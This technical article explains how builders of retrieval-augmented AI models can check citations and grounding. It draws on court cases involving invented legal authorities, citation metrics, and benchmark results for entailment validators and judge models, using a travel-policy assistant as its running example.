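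In a small comparison Yeung published in 2024, an ordinary RAG system and a version with deterministic quoting each answered 60 questions. The comparison used GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The counts in the table are calculated from Yeung's percentages.

| | Ordinary RAG | Deterministic quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with hallucinations outside the quotations | 7 (12%) | 1 (2%) |
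| Answers with a relevant quotation or data | 54 (90%) | 55 (92%) |
| Questions answered | 50 (83%) | 53 (88%) |

Yeung concludes that the method doesn't seem to lower quality and may improve it slightly. The results are consistent with that, but 60 questions are too few to rule out a modest loss. Even the fall from seven hallucinations to one could be due to chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

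The deterministic version also had different chunks and a different prompt, either of which could explain an improvement. The model wrote its references without constrained decoding, so the test can't show whether masking harms answers.

A builder can test this by running the same questions with and without the schema, keeping the model, passages and reasoning effort the same. The builder also needs to count abstentions separately. If the schema has no way to mark information as missing, for example, abstentions will fall and unsupported answers will rise, while answers to ordinary questions may look as good as before.

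## Checking citations

"$75 a day [S2]" can still reach the finished answer, whatever format the builder requires. Software can run a citation check, which tests the link between each sentence and the source it names. Of the five tests in the table, the first three need only a few lines of ordinary code. The last two take more work because they depend on what the text means.

| Test | Method | Result for "$75 a day [S2]" |
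|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the identifier in the index | Passes |
| Did the model receive it for this question? | Compare it with the saved list of passages | Passes |
| Does the quotation occur in it? | Search the passage for the quoted words | Nothing to test, since the reply quotes nothing |
| Does it back the sentence? | A person or a model compares the two | Fails |
| Does every sentence that needs a citation have one? | Find unlabelled sentences and judge whether they make a claim | Passes |

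The quick tests miss this error, but they are worth running first because an answer that fails one doesn't need a slower check.

### Whether the source exists

Courts offer some of the best public evidence of what happens when citations go unchecked, because opponents have a reason to check each other's filings and judges publish their findings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The list had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 in May 2026. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted 2,184 in October 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without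 anyone finding a mistake. Some of the growth may come from courts looking harder.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The software therefore has to check each citation against a list that the model didn't write, rather than ask the model whether its source is real.

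Review by a second person doesn't reliably replace looking up the citation either. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed at age 11. Her written record referred three times to a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision, *R v J*. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports, citing the High Court judgment, that a more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the error after they received the record in October. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. The judgment doesn't mention AI, but the case is evidence of how long a false citation can go unnoticed.

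In an earlier extradition case, the CPS cited two invented authorities in its grounds of opposition, and a barrister's later document repeated them, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). The CPS accepted that AI was the likely source. Lawyers on both sides eventually looked for the cases and couldn't find them, the Law Gazette reports.

A RAG system could spread an invented authority in the same way. If a law firm indexed those grounds of opposition, its assistant could retrieve them and repeat the false authorities with a correct label. The label would pass every test in the table because the retrieved document exists and names the authorities. Software for legal work should therefore also look up any case mentioned in the answer's text.

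Free Law Project, the non-profit that Hicks writes for, offers a free tool called Citation Lookup, which finds one citation at a time. A version for developers compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in the organisation's database and flags the ones it can't find. A flagged citation may still be real, since no legal database is complete. Checking is easier for the travel assistant's builder, who owns the whole index and can be certain that an identifier missing from it is wrong.

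Citation-checking software should compare the case's name as well as the numbers in the citation. A legal technology executive quoted in The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* warns that AI can alter individual numbers. The altered citation may then match a different real case.

A claim can also be true even if its source is invented. In *R (Ayinde) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the claimant's lawyers cited five fake cases. Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) quotes the judge as finding one of the legal points "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", although the case cited for it was fake. Checking only whether the statement was true would have missed the fake citation.

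### Whether the model received it

A model can cite a real source that wasn't in the prompt. It might name the company's expenses handbook because a user mentioned it, or repeat a document title from its training data. The handbook may contain the right answer, but its text wasn't in the prompt, so the citation is at best a good guess. The software can reject such citations by comparing each cited identifier with the list of passages it saved when it built the prompt.

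Short labels can point to the wrong passage if the software reuses them within a conversation. If numbering restarts at S1 for each question, S2 might be the rule on international trips in the first reply and a passage about taxis in the third. A model that repeats its sentence about international trips in the third reply, label included, would then cite the taxi passage. That citation would pass this test because the current prompt contains an S2. The builder can avoid the problem by never reusing a label within a conversation.

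### Whether the quotation is real

A citation can name a real source but misquote it. The Daily Record describes a Maryland law firm whose briefs misquoted cases. Two partners said they had found the cases in Westlaw, a legal database, and that an AI system they used for editing had introduced the errors. Checking only that the cases existed would not have revealed the misquotations.

The simplest test searches the cited passage for the exact characters of the quotation. It never accepts an altered quotation if the software compares the whole quotation. But it rejects genuine ones over trivial differences, such as a capital letter or a word that the PDF split across two lines. Many builders therefore normalise both texts before comparing them. The normalised test in this table ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation.

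| Stored text | Model's quotation | Exact match | Normalised match | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to $60 a day | Up to $60 a day | Rejects | Accepts | Accept |
| domes- tic trips | domestic trips | Rejects | Accepts | Accept |
| $7.50 a day | $750 a day | Rejects | Accepts | Reject |
| up to $60 a day | up to $80 a day | Rejects | Rejects | Reject |

The third row shows why the software should keep decimal points and minus signs. Normalisation can damage numbers in other ways too. One common Unicode setting turns 10² into 102.

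Some tools go further and accept any quotation that is nearly the same as the source. This is dangerous for a policy assistant. The sentence in S1 has 41 characters, and changing $60 to $80 alters only one of them, so the false version is still 97.6% identical and would pass a 95% threshold. Near matches are better used to find the passage the model was probably quoting, so that the software can display the stored text instead.

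Omitting words can reverse the meaning of a quotation. If a policy reads "Alcohol is not reimbursed," the quotation "Alcohol is ... reimbursed" uses only words from the source, in the right order. A test that splits the quotation at the dots and searches for each part would accept it. The builder can forbid omissions or have the software fill in the missing words before it displays the quotation. A minimum length also helps, because a fragment like "a day" occurs in almost any text, so finding it doesn't show that the source supports the claim.

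### Whether the source backs the sentence

Hicks divides AI's mistakes in legal work into four kinds and gives a way to catch each one. The last column applies them to the travel assistant.

| Mistake | What catches it in legal work | Equivalent in the travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Citation Lookup | "$75 a day [S9]", when there is no S9 |
| A real case that doesn't support the point | A careful read of the case | "$75 a day [S2]" |
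| A real case that a court has overturned | A citator, which tracks how later courts treated a case | A correct citation to last year's policy |
| A weak argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | A correct answer that ignores the employee's actual problem |

Citation Lookup shows the reader where to find a case but doesn't test whether the case supports the argument. In *Mata*, Charlotin counts seven misrepresented cases and a false quotation, along with ten fabricated cases. The same issue came up in the boy's case when the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision. That name would pass a lookup, but the boy's lawyers argued that the case didn't contain the legal propositions she had drawn from it.

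Fan and colleagues' results with web search suggest that once a model has access to sources, unsupported sentences are a much bigger problem than invented references. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rates of retrieval-based legal research tools at 17 to 33%. A builder who runs only the easiest tests will miss most such errors.

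The more demanding test is whether the passage entails the sentence. A person can judge this, but a builder who has to check thousands of answers a day needs a model, which will make some mistakes. The software should give the model each sentence in full, as AIS requires.

Sentences without citations also need a test, or the model could avoid the check by leaving off the citation. Code can find these sentences easily, but deciding which of them need a source takes some judgment. "I hope this helps" doesn't need one, but "Most offices in Asia allow $75" does. A cautious builder can require a citation for everything except a short list of fixed sentences.

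### Citation recall and citation precision

To compare two versions of a system, the builder has to turn these verdicts into scores. The usual ones come from ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations that Gao, Yen and colleagues published in 2023. Let s be a sentence and C the set of passages it cites. C ⊨ s means that the passages, joined together, entail the sentence. Then

recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and C ⊨ s, and otherwise 0

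Precision scores each cited passage c separately:

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and either c ⊨ s or (C without c) ⊭ s, and otherwise 0

A passage counts if the sentence has full support and the passage either supports it alone or is needed to complete the support. Citation recall is the average over all sentences in the answer, and citation precision is the average over all citations. A three-sentence answer from the travel assistant might score as follows.

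| Sentence | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic meals are limited to $60 a day [S1] [S2]. | 1 | S1: 1, S2: 0 |
| The regional office sets limits for international trips [S2]. | 1 | S2: 1 |
| The limit for Japan is $75 a day [S2]. | 0 | S2: 0 |

Two of the three sentences have support, so recall is 67%. Two of the four citations count, so precision is 50%. The F1 score is 57%. The citation to S2 in the first sentence doesn't count because S1 alone supports that sentence. If one sentence had stated both the $60 limit and the regional office's role, it would have needed both passages, and both citations would have counted.

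An unnecessary citation and an invented limit lower the scores in similar ways, although the invented limit does far more harm. The scores also give no credit for abstaining. If the assistant replaced its last sentence with "The passages give no figure for Japan" and cited nothing, precision would rise to 67%, but the missing citation would keep recall at 67%. A builder should leave such sentences out of the calculation. The builder should also measure usefulness, because an assistant could score 100% on both measures by giving only the domestic limit.

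### Removing unsupported sentences before the final answer

A check can also improve an answer while the system is still writing it. Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, do this in three stages, none of which requires retraining the model:

1. The model answers from all the retrieved passages and cites them. An entailment model compares each sentence with its cited passages, and the software deletes any sentence that fails.
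2. The model looks at each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and if so answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model tests these sentences too. The software labels the ones that pass, so the model doesn't have to choose the citation.
3. The model combines the surviving sentences into one answer, removes repetition, and merges the citations.

The tests of VeriCite used 2,948 questions from four datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue have questions that require facts from several passages. Each system received five passages per question. The table compares VeriCite with a plain prompt that shows the model two examples and asks for citations. All figures are percentages.

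| Model | Citation F1, plain prompt | Citation F1, VeriCite | Answer correctness, plain prompt | Answer correctness, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.2 | 57.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |

Citation F1 rose by about 9 points on average. Average correctness hardly changed, but VeriCite made answers more correct on ASQA for all five models and less correct on ELI5 for all five. ELI5 answers explain how or why something happens, which often requires combining several facts, so the filter may have removed useful sentences that no single passage stated outright.

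The entailment check seems to account for the better citations. When Qian and colleagues switched it off for Llama on ASQA, correctness stayed the same, but citation F1 fell from 77.7% to 68.9%, slightly below the 69.5% with the plain prompt. So the extra drafting helped the model find answers but didn't improve its citations.

The choice of checker also mattered. On 200 ASQA questions, citation F1 was 80.1% with TRUE, the specialised entailment model, 79.2% with the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0% when Llama checked its own sentences. This is a reason not to let a small model verify its own work. But the comparison may favour TRUE, because VeriCite uses it to filter sentences and ALCE's standard scoring uses it too. If the filter wrongly rejects a sentence, the scorer would probably have marked it down as well, so deleting it raises the score without improving the answer.

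With five passages, VeriCite can need 12 calls to the language model instead of one: a first answer, five decisions about usefulness, five separate answers and a final version. The last stage also produces new text after the checks have finished. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the meaning of the verified sentences, but the model could still merge two of them into a false one, so the citation check is worth running again on the final answer. The five models tested were all small, and a stronger model may produce fewer bad citations for VeriCite to remove.

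### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the source supports the sentence, and faithful if the model actually used that source to produce the sentence. Suppose an employee asks for the domestic meal limit, and the model answers $60 because many published policies have that limit. If it then adds "[S1]", and S1 happens to give the same limit, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

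All the tests described so far concern correctness. To see how a model decides to cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a sentence that gave the answer and once with a similar sentence about something else. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. The researchers then copied intermediate results, called activations, from one run into the other, and measured how far this changed the model's preference for starting a citation over ending the sentence:

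score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the behavior seen with the relevant document, and 0 means they had no effect.

Many components contributed to the decision, and none could restore it alone. One important signal came from "Uganda", a name that appeared in both the document and the question. The word in the question was identical in both runs, yet copying the model's internal representation of it from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that a citation may come from a process running alongside the one that produces the answer.

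If so, a model could cite a passage about hotels in Japan for an invented meal limit there, just because the passage names the country. The experiment didn't test this, because its irrelevant documents were about other subjects and matching names was enough to identify the relevant one. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital. The researchers also studied only one small model and, as they acknowledge, didn't trace how it produced its answers, so they couldn't show that the two processes were separate.

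Once someone has confirmed that the domestic limit in S1 is $60, faithfulness makes no difference to an employee who only needs that figure. It matters more to the builder, because if Finance changes S1 to $70, a model that reads the passage will give the new limit, while one that relies on memory may keep answering "$60 a day [S1]". The support test should catch that answer, but it won't catch every unsupported one. If it misses 20%, then 4 answers a day would pass the check from a model that writes 20 unsupported answers a day, and 20 would pass from a model that writes 100.

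Faithfulness also matters when a citation is supposed to record the reasons for a decision. The boy's lawyers needed to know which authority the prosecutor had relied on when she continued the case. They could not have learned this from a citation to a different authority, even one that supported the same result.

Van Dort and Heuss argue that nobody can judge faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone. That is true of a single answer, but a builder can learn something by changing the input. If the software replaces $60 in S1 with an unusual figure such as $63.40 and the answer changes to match, the model must have taken the figure from the passage. Jeripity Venkata's experiment was similar, and most of the models almost always adopted the document's false answer. So when a passage states an answer clearly, current models usually seem to use it. A builder can't run this test on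 "$75 a day [S2]", because S2 contains no figure to change.

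## Checking each claim against the retrieved text

The validator that decides whether S2 supports "$75 a day" is usually a second model. It compares the answer with the retrieved text one claim at a time. On one set of difficult summaries, the best method missed almost a fifth of those that contained a clear error.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose an employee asks for the meal limits for domestic trips and for Japan, and the assistant replies, "Domestic trips have a limit of $60 a day. In Japan it's $75, which the regional office sets." A typical validator has five steps:

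1. Split the answer into claims. The second sentence contains two.
2. Restore missing context. "It's $75" becomes "The daily meal limit for Japan is $75."
3. Select the evidence, which can be the cited passage or every passage the model received.
4. Estimate the probability that each passage entails each claim.
5. Combine the scores. A claim usually gets the highest score that any passage gives it.

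The scores in this table are invented, but they show what the result might look like.

| Claim | Score with S1 | Score with S2 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The daily meal limit for domestic trips is $60. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| The daily meal limit for Japan is $75. | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| The regional office sets the limit for Japan. | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Checking three claims against two passages takes six comparisons, and the number grows quickly. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of short biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking one biography against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

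Skipping the second step can let an error pass the check. If the assistant answers the question about Japan with "It's $60 a day," S1 seems to support the sentence, even though it doesn't support the full version, "The daily meal limit for Japan is $60." Statements that are unclear by themselves are common in test data too. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) discarded about 42% of their initial examples because a model judged the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself. One of them was "This is not considered overpopulation."

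Even so, when Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to restore context to claims, the validators were no more accurate. GPT-4 rewrote between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. The documents were probably close enough to the subject of each claim for a validator to guess what "it" meant. A travel assistant can't rely on that, because its passages often give limits for several kinds of trip.

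The evidence for splitting sentences into claims is also mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compares the two approaches on four sets of summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported items a validator accepts and the share of unsupported items it rejects. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Validator | Claim by claim | Whole summary at once |
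|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 68.8 | 62.5 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 71.2 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 72.1 | 76.2 |

Splitting helped the two smallest models and seems to have hurt the larger ones, although the larger models' prompts also differed. Splitting may hurt because each extra claim gives the validator another chance to reject a good summary. It can also lose part of the meaning. "The office cut the limit because of complaints" might become "The office cut the limit" and "There were complaints," and the documents could support both claims without supporting the causal link between them.

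Splitting sentences into separate claims is still worth considering because it shows the builder which claim failed. But it multiplied the cost by two to four in Tang and colleagues' tests, so a builder with a strong model may prefer to check whole sentences first and split only the ones that fail.

### Why an average hides errors

Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, describes a system that adds some of its own answers to its document collection, so that later searches can find them. Before storing an answer, it calculates the average entailment score over the n sentences:

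grounding = (1/n) × Σ (highest entailment score for sentence s)

An answer needs a grounding score of at least 0.65, along with passing two other tests. Suppose an answer has nine sentences that score 0.98 and one invented sentence that scores 0.02. Its average is

(9 × 0.98 + 0.02) / 10 = 0.884

which is well above the threshold. Even three invented sentences out of ten would pass, with an average of 0.692. The average for the travel assistant's three claims is exactly 0.65, so that answer would pass as well.

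Using an average as the rule is especially risky for this system, because a later answer could cite a stored error as a source and pass every check. Chinthala reports that the system runs the grounding check, but not how many unsupported sentences it stored, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happened.

The minimum is a much better rule. The ten-sentence answer has a minimum of 0.02 and fails. Setting a threshold for each claim gives the same verdict on the whole answer and identifies which sentence failed. Multiplying the scores works less well, because an answer with 50 well-supported claims at 0.98 each would score only 0.36.

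Judging an answer by its lowest claim score makes false alarms more common. If a validator wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 40% of fully supported ten-claim answers (1 − 0.95^10). Averaging reduces these false alarms only by letting high scores offset low ones, and some of the low scores belong to invented claims. It is better to keep a threshold for each claim and either use a more accurate validator or act only on the claims that fail. An average can still be useful for tracking a system's quality from week to week.

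### Four kinds of validator

The costs in this table come from Tang and colleagues, who ran about 13,000 checks with each model in 2024.

| Validator | What it receives | What it returns | Cost of 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| String and number matching | Words or figures from a claim, and the passages | Found or not found | Almost nothing |
| Small classifier (MiniCheck, 770 million parameters) | A claim and a passage | A score from 0 to 1 | $0.24 |
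| Large model as judge (GPT-4) | Claims or a whole answer, with the passages | A verdict, with reasons if requested | $107 |
| Cloud groundedness service | An answer and its sources | A score or the unsupported parts | Depends on the provider |

Because string matching ignores context and rejects correct totals, it works best as a first filter that sends suspicious numbers to a slower check.

Small classifiers read a claim and a passage and return a score for how well the passage supports the claim. Vectara's open version of HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, has only 110 million parameters. MiniCheck is larger and was trained partly on synthetic examples. For each one, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that supported a fact only when taken together, then worked them into a document. If the fact was "The limit in Japan is $90," the sentences might be "The Tokyo office sets the limit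 for Japan" and "The Tokyo office allows $90." Removing either sentence left a document that no longer supported the fact. These examples taught the classifier to look for every piece of evidence instead of accepting a passage that merely resembles the claim.

On Tang and colleagues' collection of ten datasets, the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Checking 12 claims against five passages takes 60 checks, which would have cost about 49 cents with GPT-4 and a tenth of a cent with MiniCheck. A judge model can check a list of claims in one call, which narrows the cost gap.

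Large models have improved since then. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several on 12 datasets, most of them from the same collection. GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0 and o3 82.1, while GPT-4o averaged 76.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 without reasoning and 84.4 with it, so builders should probably enable reasoning in the judge if the delay is acceptable. Scores also depended heavily on the text. GPT-4o scored 62.3 on one set of news summaries and 86.9 on another dataset.

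The same researchers trained FaithLens, a classifier with 8 billion parameters that explains its verdicts. During training, an explanation earned a reward if it helped a weaker model reach the right verdict. These explanations can save time for a person reviewing rejected claims, but an explanation that helps a weaker model may not describe how FaithLens reached its verdict. Si and colleagues report that FaithLens outperforms o3 and GPT-5.2 at much lower cost. They ran this comparison themselves, so it is a reason to try the model rather than independent confirmation of its performance.

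Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer groundedness checks as cloud services, so the builder doesn't have to run a classifier. Seo and colleagues tested 13 validators, but none of these services. Before paying for one, a builder should find out whether it scores individual claims or only whole answers, because a single score for a whole answer may hide the same errors as an average. The provider may also update the model, so the builder should keep a set of labelled claims and retest the service on them from time to time.

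Every validator adds a delay, because the software can't show a sentence until the check finishes. Chinthala's system took 71 seconds per question on a consumer graphics card. A version that stored every answer without checks took 54 seconds, and ordinary RAG took 32. A production system would be much faster and could run its checks in parallel.

### FaithBench and FaithJudge

Most unsupported claims in older test sets are easy to spot. To find harder ones, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected summaries by ten models and kept the passages on which five popular detectors disagreed most. The final set has 660 summaries of 66 short passages. Two or three people read each summary and marked any problem as one of three kinds:

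- **Unwanted:** the passage contradicts the statement, or the statement has no support and isn't a known fact.
- **Benign:** the statement goes beyond the passage, but common knowledge or reasoning supports it.
- **Questionable:** readers could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

A summary with no problems counted as consistent. The annotators, many of them experts in hallucination detection, sometimes agreed no better than chance before they discussed their answers. After the discussion, their agreement on consistent and unwanted summaries was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.58 when questionable summaries were a separate category.

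The 12 detectors had balanced accuracies between 45% and 58%. The researchers deliberately chose passages that detectors found difficult, so the detectors may be more accurate on ordinary answers. But GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck, which were not used to choose the passages, also scored below 58%. Vectara's commercial version of HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, compared with 51.4% for the open version.

FaithJudge gives the judge nine annotated summaries of an article before it assesses a tenth summary of the same article. Vectara's researchers tested this on an expanded set of 750 summaries, using only those that most annotators labeled "consistent" or "unwanted".

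| Judge | Balanced accuracy without examples | Balanced accuracy with annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 68.8 | 84.0 |

When given examples, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. Its miss rate, the share of unsupported items it let through, was 19%, and its false alarm rate, the share of supported items it rejected, was 13%. With more examples, it caught more errors and raised only slightly more false alarms.

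The improvement is smaller on other tasks. According to the poster for *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on question answering from 81.6% to 85.4%. This gain is probably closer to what a RAG builder can expect, although the answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

FaithJudge needs annotated answers based on the same source. A builder won't have these for a new passage, but preparing them is practical for passages that come up repeatedly. The travel assistant's builder could label ten answers about the meal rules and show them to the judge whenever S1 and S2 are in the prompt. For other passages, general examples still help. Seo and colleagues put the same nine examples in every prompt, which raised o1's score from 85.4 to 88.7 on their cleaned-up test set.

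### Where validators go wrong

#### Claims that need several passages

Taking the highest score from any single passage works only if one passage can support the whole claim. Splitting a sentence into claims helps when it combines separate facts from S1 and S2. It doesn't help with "The limit in Osaka is $90" if one passage puts Osaka under the Tokyo office and another gives that office's limit. In that case, the validator has to check the claim against both passages together.

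Small classifiers struggle most with claims like these. The table shows results from Seo and colleagues in macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. ClearCheck is a classifier they trained on extra examples that require several steps.

| Test | o1 with examples | MiniCheck 7B | ClearCheck 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 93.2 | 89.8 | 87.5 |
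| Facts from several documents (HoVer) | 85.3 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
| Tables, data files and other complex sources (CoverBench) | 75.1 | 59.3 | 66.0 |

The extra training closed more than half of MiniCheck's gap to o1 on HoVer, but less than half on CoverBench. A builder whose documents contain many tables should therefore be cautious about relying on a small classifier.

#### Inference and arithmetic

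A strict validator will reject "$180 for a three-day domestic trip", and a lenient one may accept a wrong total. To avoid both problems, the builder can require the model to output the calculation, 3 × $60, in a separate field. Code then checks the multiplication, and the validator checks only that S1 gives a limit of $60 a day.

Other inferences depend on what the reader knows. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a validator accepted a claim using the fact that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United, which wasn't in the document. Rounding causes similar disputes, such as whether 1000.3 in the source supports a claim of 1000. The validator's prompt should state which of these inferences to accept.

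#### Negation and lost caution

A small change in wording can alter how certain a statement is. In an example from the FaithJudge poster, an article about a chemical plant called a substance "reportedly carcinogenic" and said there were "no reports" of casualties from an earlier explosion. Grok 3's summary dropped "reportedly" and stated that there were no casualties. FaithJudge caught both changes, which a test based on shared words would probably have missed.

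No single passage entails a claim that something is missing, such as "The passages give no figure for Japan," so the software should send these claims to a sufficiency test instead.

#### Long documents

Most of these tests use short texts. Half of the FaithBench passages have between 106 and 380 words, and Tang and colleagues note that their datasets don't require combining evidence from distant parts of a text. Longer texts may partly explain why the judges in FACTS Grounding made so many mistakes, although they also had to find single unsupported claims in long answers.

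Cheng and colleagues also show how much the wording of a judge's prompt can matter by testing GPT-5 with the original prompt and a slightly modified one. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| GPT-5 as judge | Ungrounded answers accepted (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 49 | 18 |
| Modified prompt | 22 | 69 |

The modified prompt more than halved the missed errors but almost quadrupled the false alarms, and accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. It is still the better prompt for a builder who considers a missed error three times as serious as a false alarm, so builders should compare prompts by both error rates.

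#### Disputed labels

Some apparent mistakes by validators are mistakes in the labels. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 test sets and had people recheck 344 where a model's verdict contradicted the original label and was well argued. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous cases, together about 16% of the collection. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth.

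The new ranking isn't neutral either, because the researchers looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four large models disagreed with the human annotator. They would have missed any mistake that all four models shared with the annotator. Because of these problems, a difference of two or three points between validators on a public test is weak evidence that one is better.

Excluding disputed cases also makes validators look more accurate. In the FaithJudge evaluation, o3-mini's balanced accuracy with examples fell from 84.0% to 77.6% when benign and questionable summaries were counted as errors. Before comparing validators, a builder needs to decide whether to allow benign additions. For example, a travel assistant that adds common knowledge about other companies' policies could mislead employees.

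### Whether a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

A language model that checks another language model may make the same mistakes. The models learned from similar text, so both may classify an allowance of $75 for Japan as plausible. The unsupported claims that reach a validator are also ones that the underlying model was likely to generate, so they may be harder to catch than the errors in a public test.

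Part of the concern is self-preference, a model's tendency to judge its own output too favourably. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two developers for this reason. In FaithJudge, however, when three models judged the same responses, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most faithful, while Gemini ranked o3-mini slightly above itself. One comparison can't rule out self-preference, but it shows that a judge doesn't always rank its own responses first.

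Using a different developer's model may reduce self-preference, but it doesn't make the mistakes independent. Seo and colleagues report that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of their unambiguous examples. Their scores were 85.4 and 86.0. If we treat those scores as accuracies a and b, and call the rate of agreement g, the share of examples that both models got wrong is

(1 + g − a − b) / 2 = (1 + 0.853 − 0.854 − 0.860) / 2 = 7%

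If o1 and Claude made mistakes independently, both would be wrong only 0.146 × 0.140 = 2% of the time. But when o1 was wrong, Claude was also wrong in almost half of the cases. This estimate is rough because it uses F1 scores, and some of the shared mistakes may be labeling errors that nobody found.

On FaithBench, Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o scored 73.2%, 77.5% and 79.5% when given FaithJudge's examples. A majority vote of the three scored 80.7%, but would have scored around 85% if their mistakes had been independent. The vote was barely better than GPT-4o alone, even though the models came from three different developers, and o3-mini alone beat it. A builder with a fixed budget will usually do better with one stronger judge than with several weaker ones.

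These figures compare validators with each other, and they make it unlikely that a validator's errors are independent of the underlying model's. They don't measure how often a validator accepts an error that the model wrote.

Giving the validator a narrower question is a more promising response to the objection. The underlying model has to produce something helpful, whereas the validator only has to decide whether a passage gives a limit of $75 for Japan, and it can answer "no" without failing at its task. But narrowing the question isn't enough by itself. When Tang and colleagues split sentences into single facts, GPT-4's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

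Code can check part of the validator's answer if the validator has to quote the words that give the figure. The software can then confirm that the quotation is in the passage and contains the number. Neither S1 nor S2 contains 75, so the Japan claim would fail even if the validator rated it plausible. This method needs an exception for calculated totals, and the validator must still detect that a quotation about $60 applies only to domestic trips.

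To estimate how many errors the two models share, the builder can run the validator on unsupported claims that people have found in the assistant's real answers. If it catches 24 out of 32, its estimated miss rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 40%. This rough figure is more useful than a precise one from a public test because it is based on mistakes that the assistant's underlying model makes.

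## What to do when a check fails

Suppose the validator rejects only one of the three claims in the reply "Domestic trips have a limit of $60 a day. In Japan it's $75, which the regional office sets." The software has at least seven ways to respond.

| Response | What the employee might see | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | "Domestic trips have a limit of $60 a day. The regional office sets the limit for Japan." | The answer loses something it needed |
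| Replace it with source text | "Limits for international trips are set by the regional office," in place of the $75 claim | The software picks the wrong sentence |
| Rewrite it | "The passages give no figure for Japan." | The new version contains a new error |
| Regenerate the answer | A new draft, perhaps with a limit of $80 | A different error gets past the validator |
| Show the passages alone | S1 and S2 | The employee misreads them |
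| Abstain | "I can't answer this from the travel policy." | The $60 limit disappears too |
| Send it to a person | A reply from the travel desk the next day | Delay and staff time |

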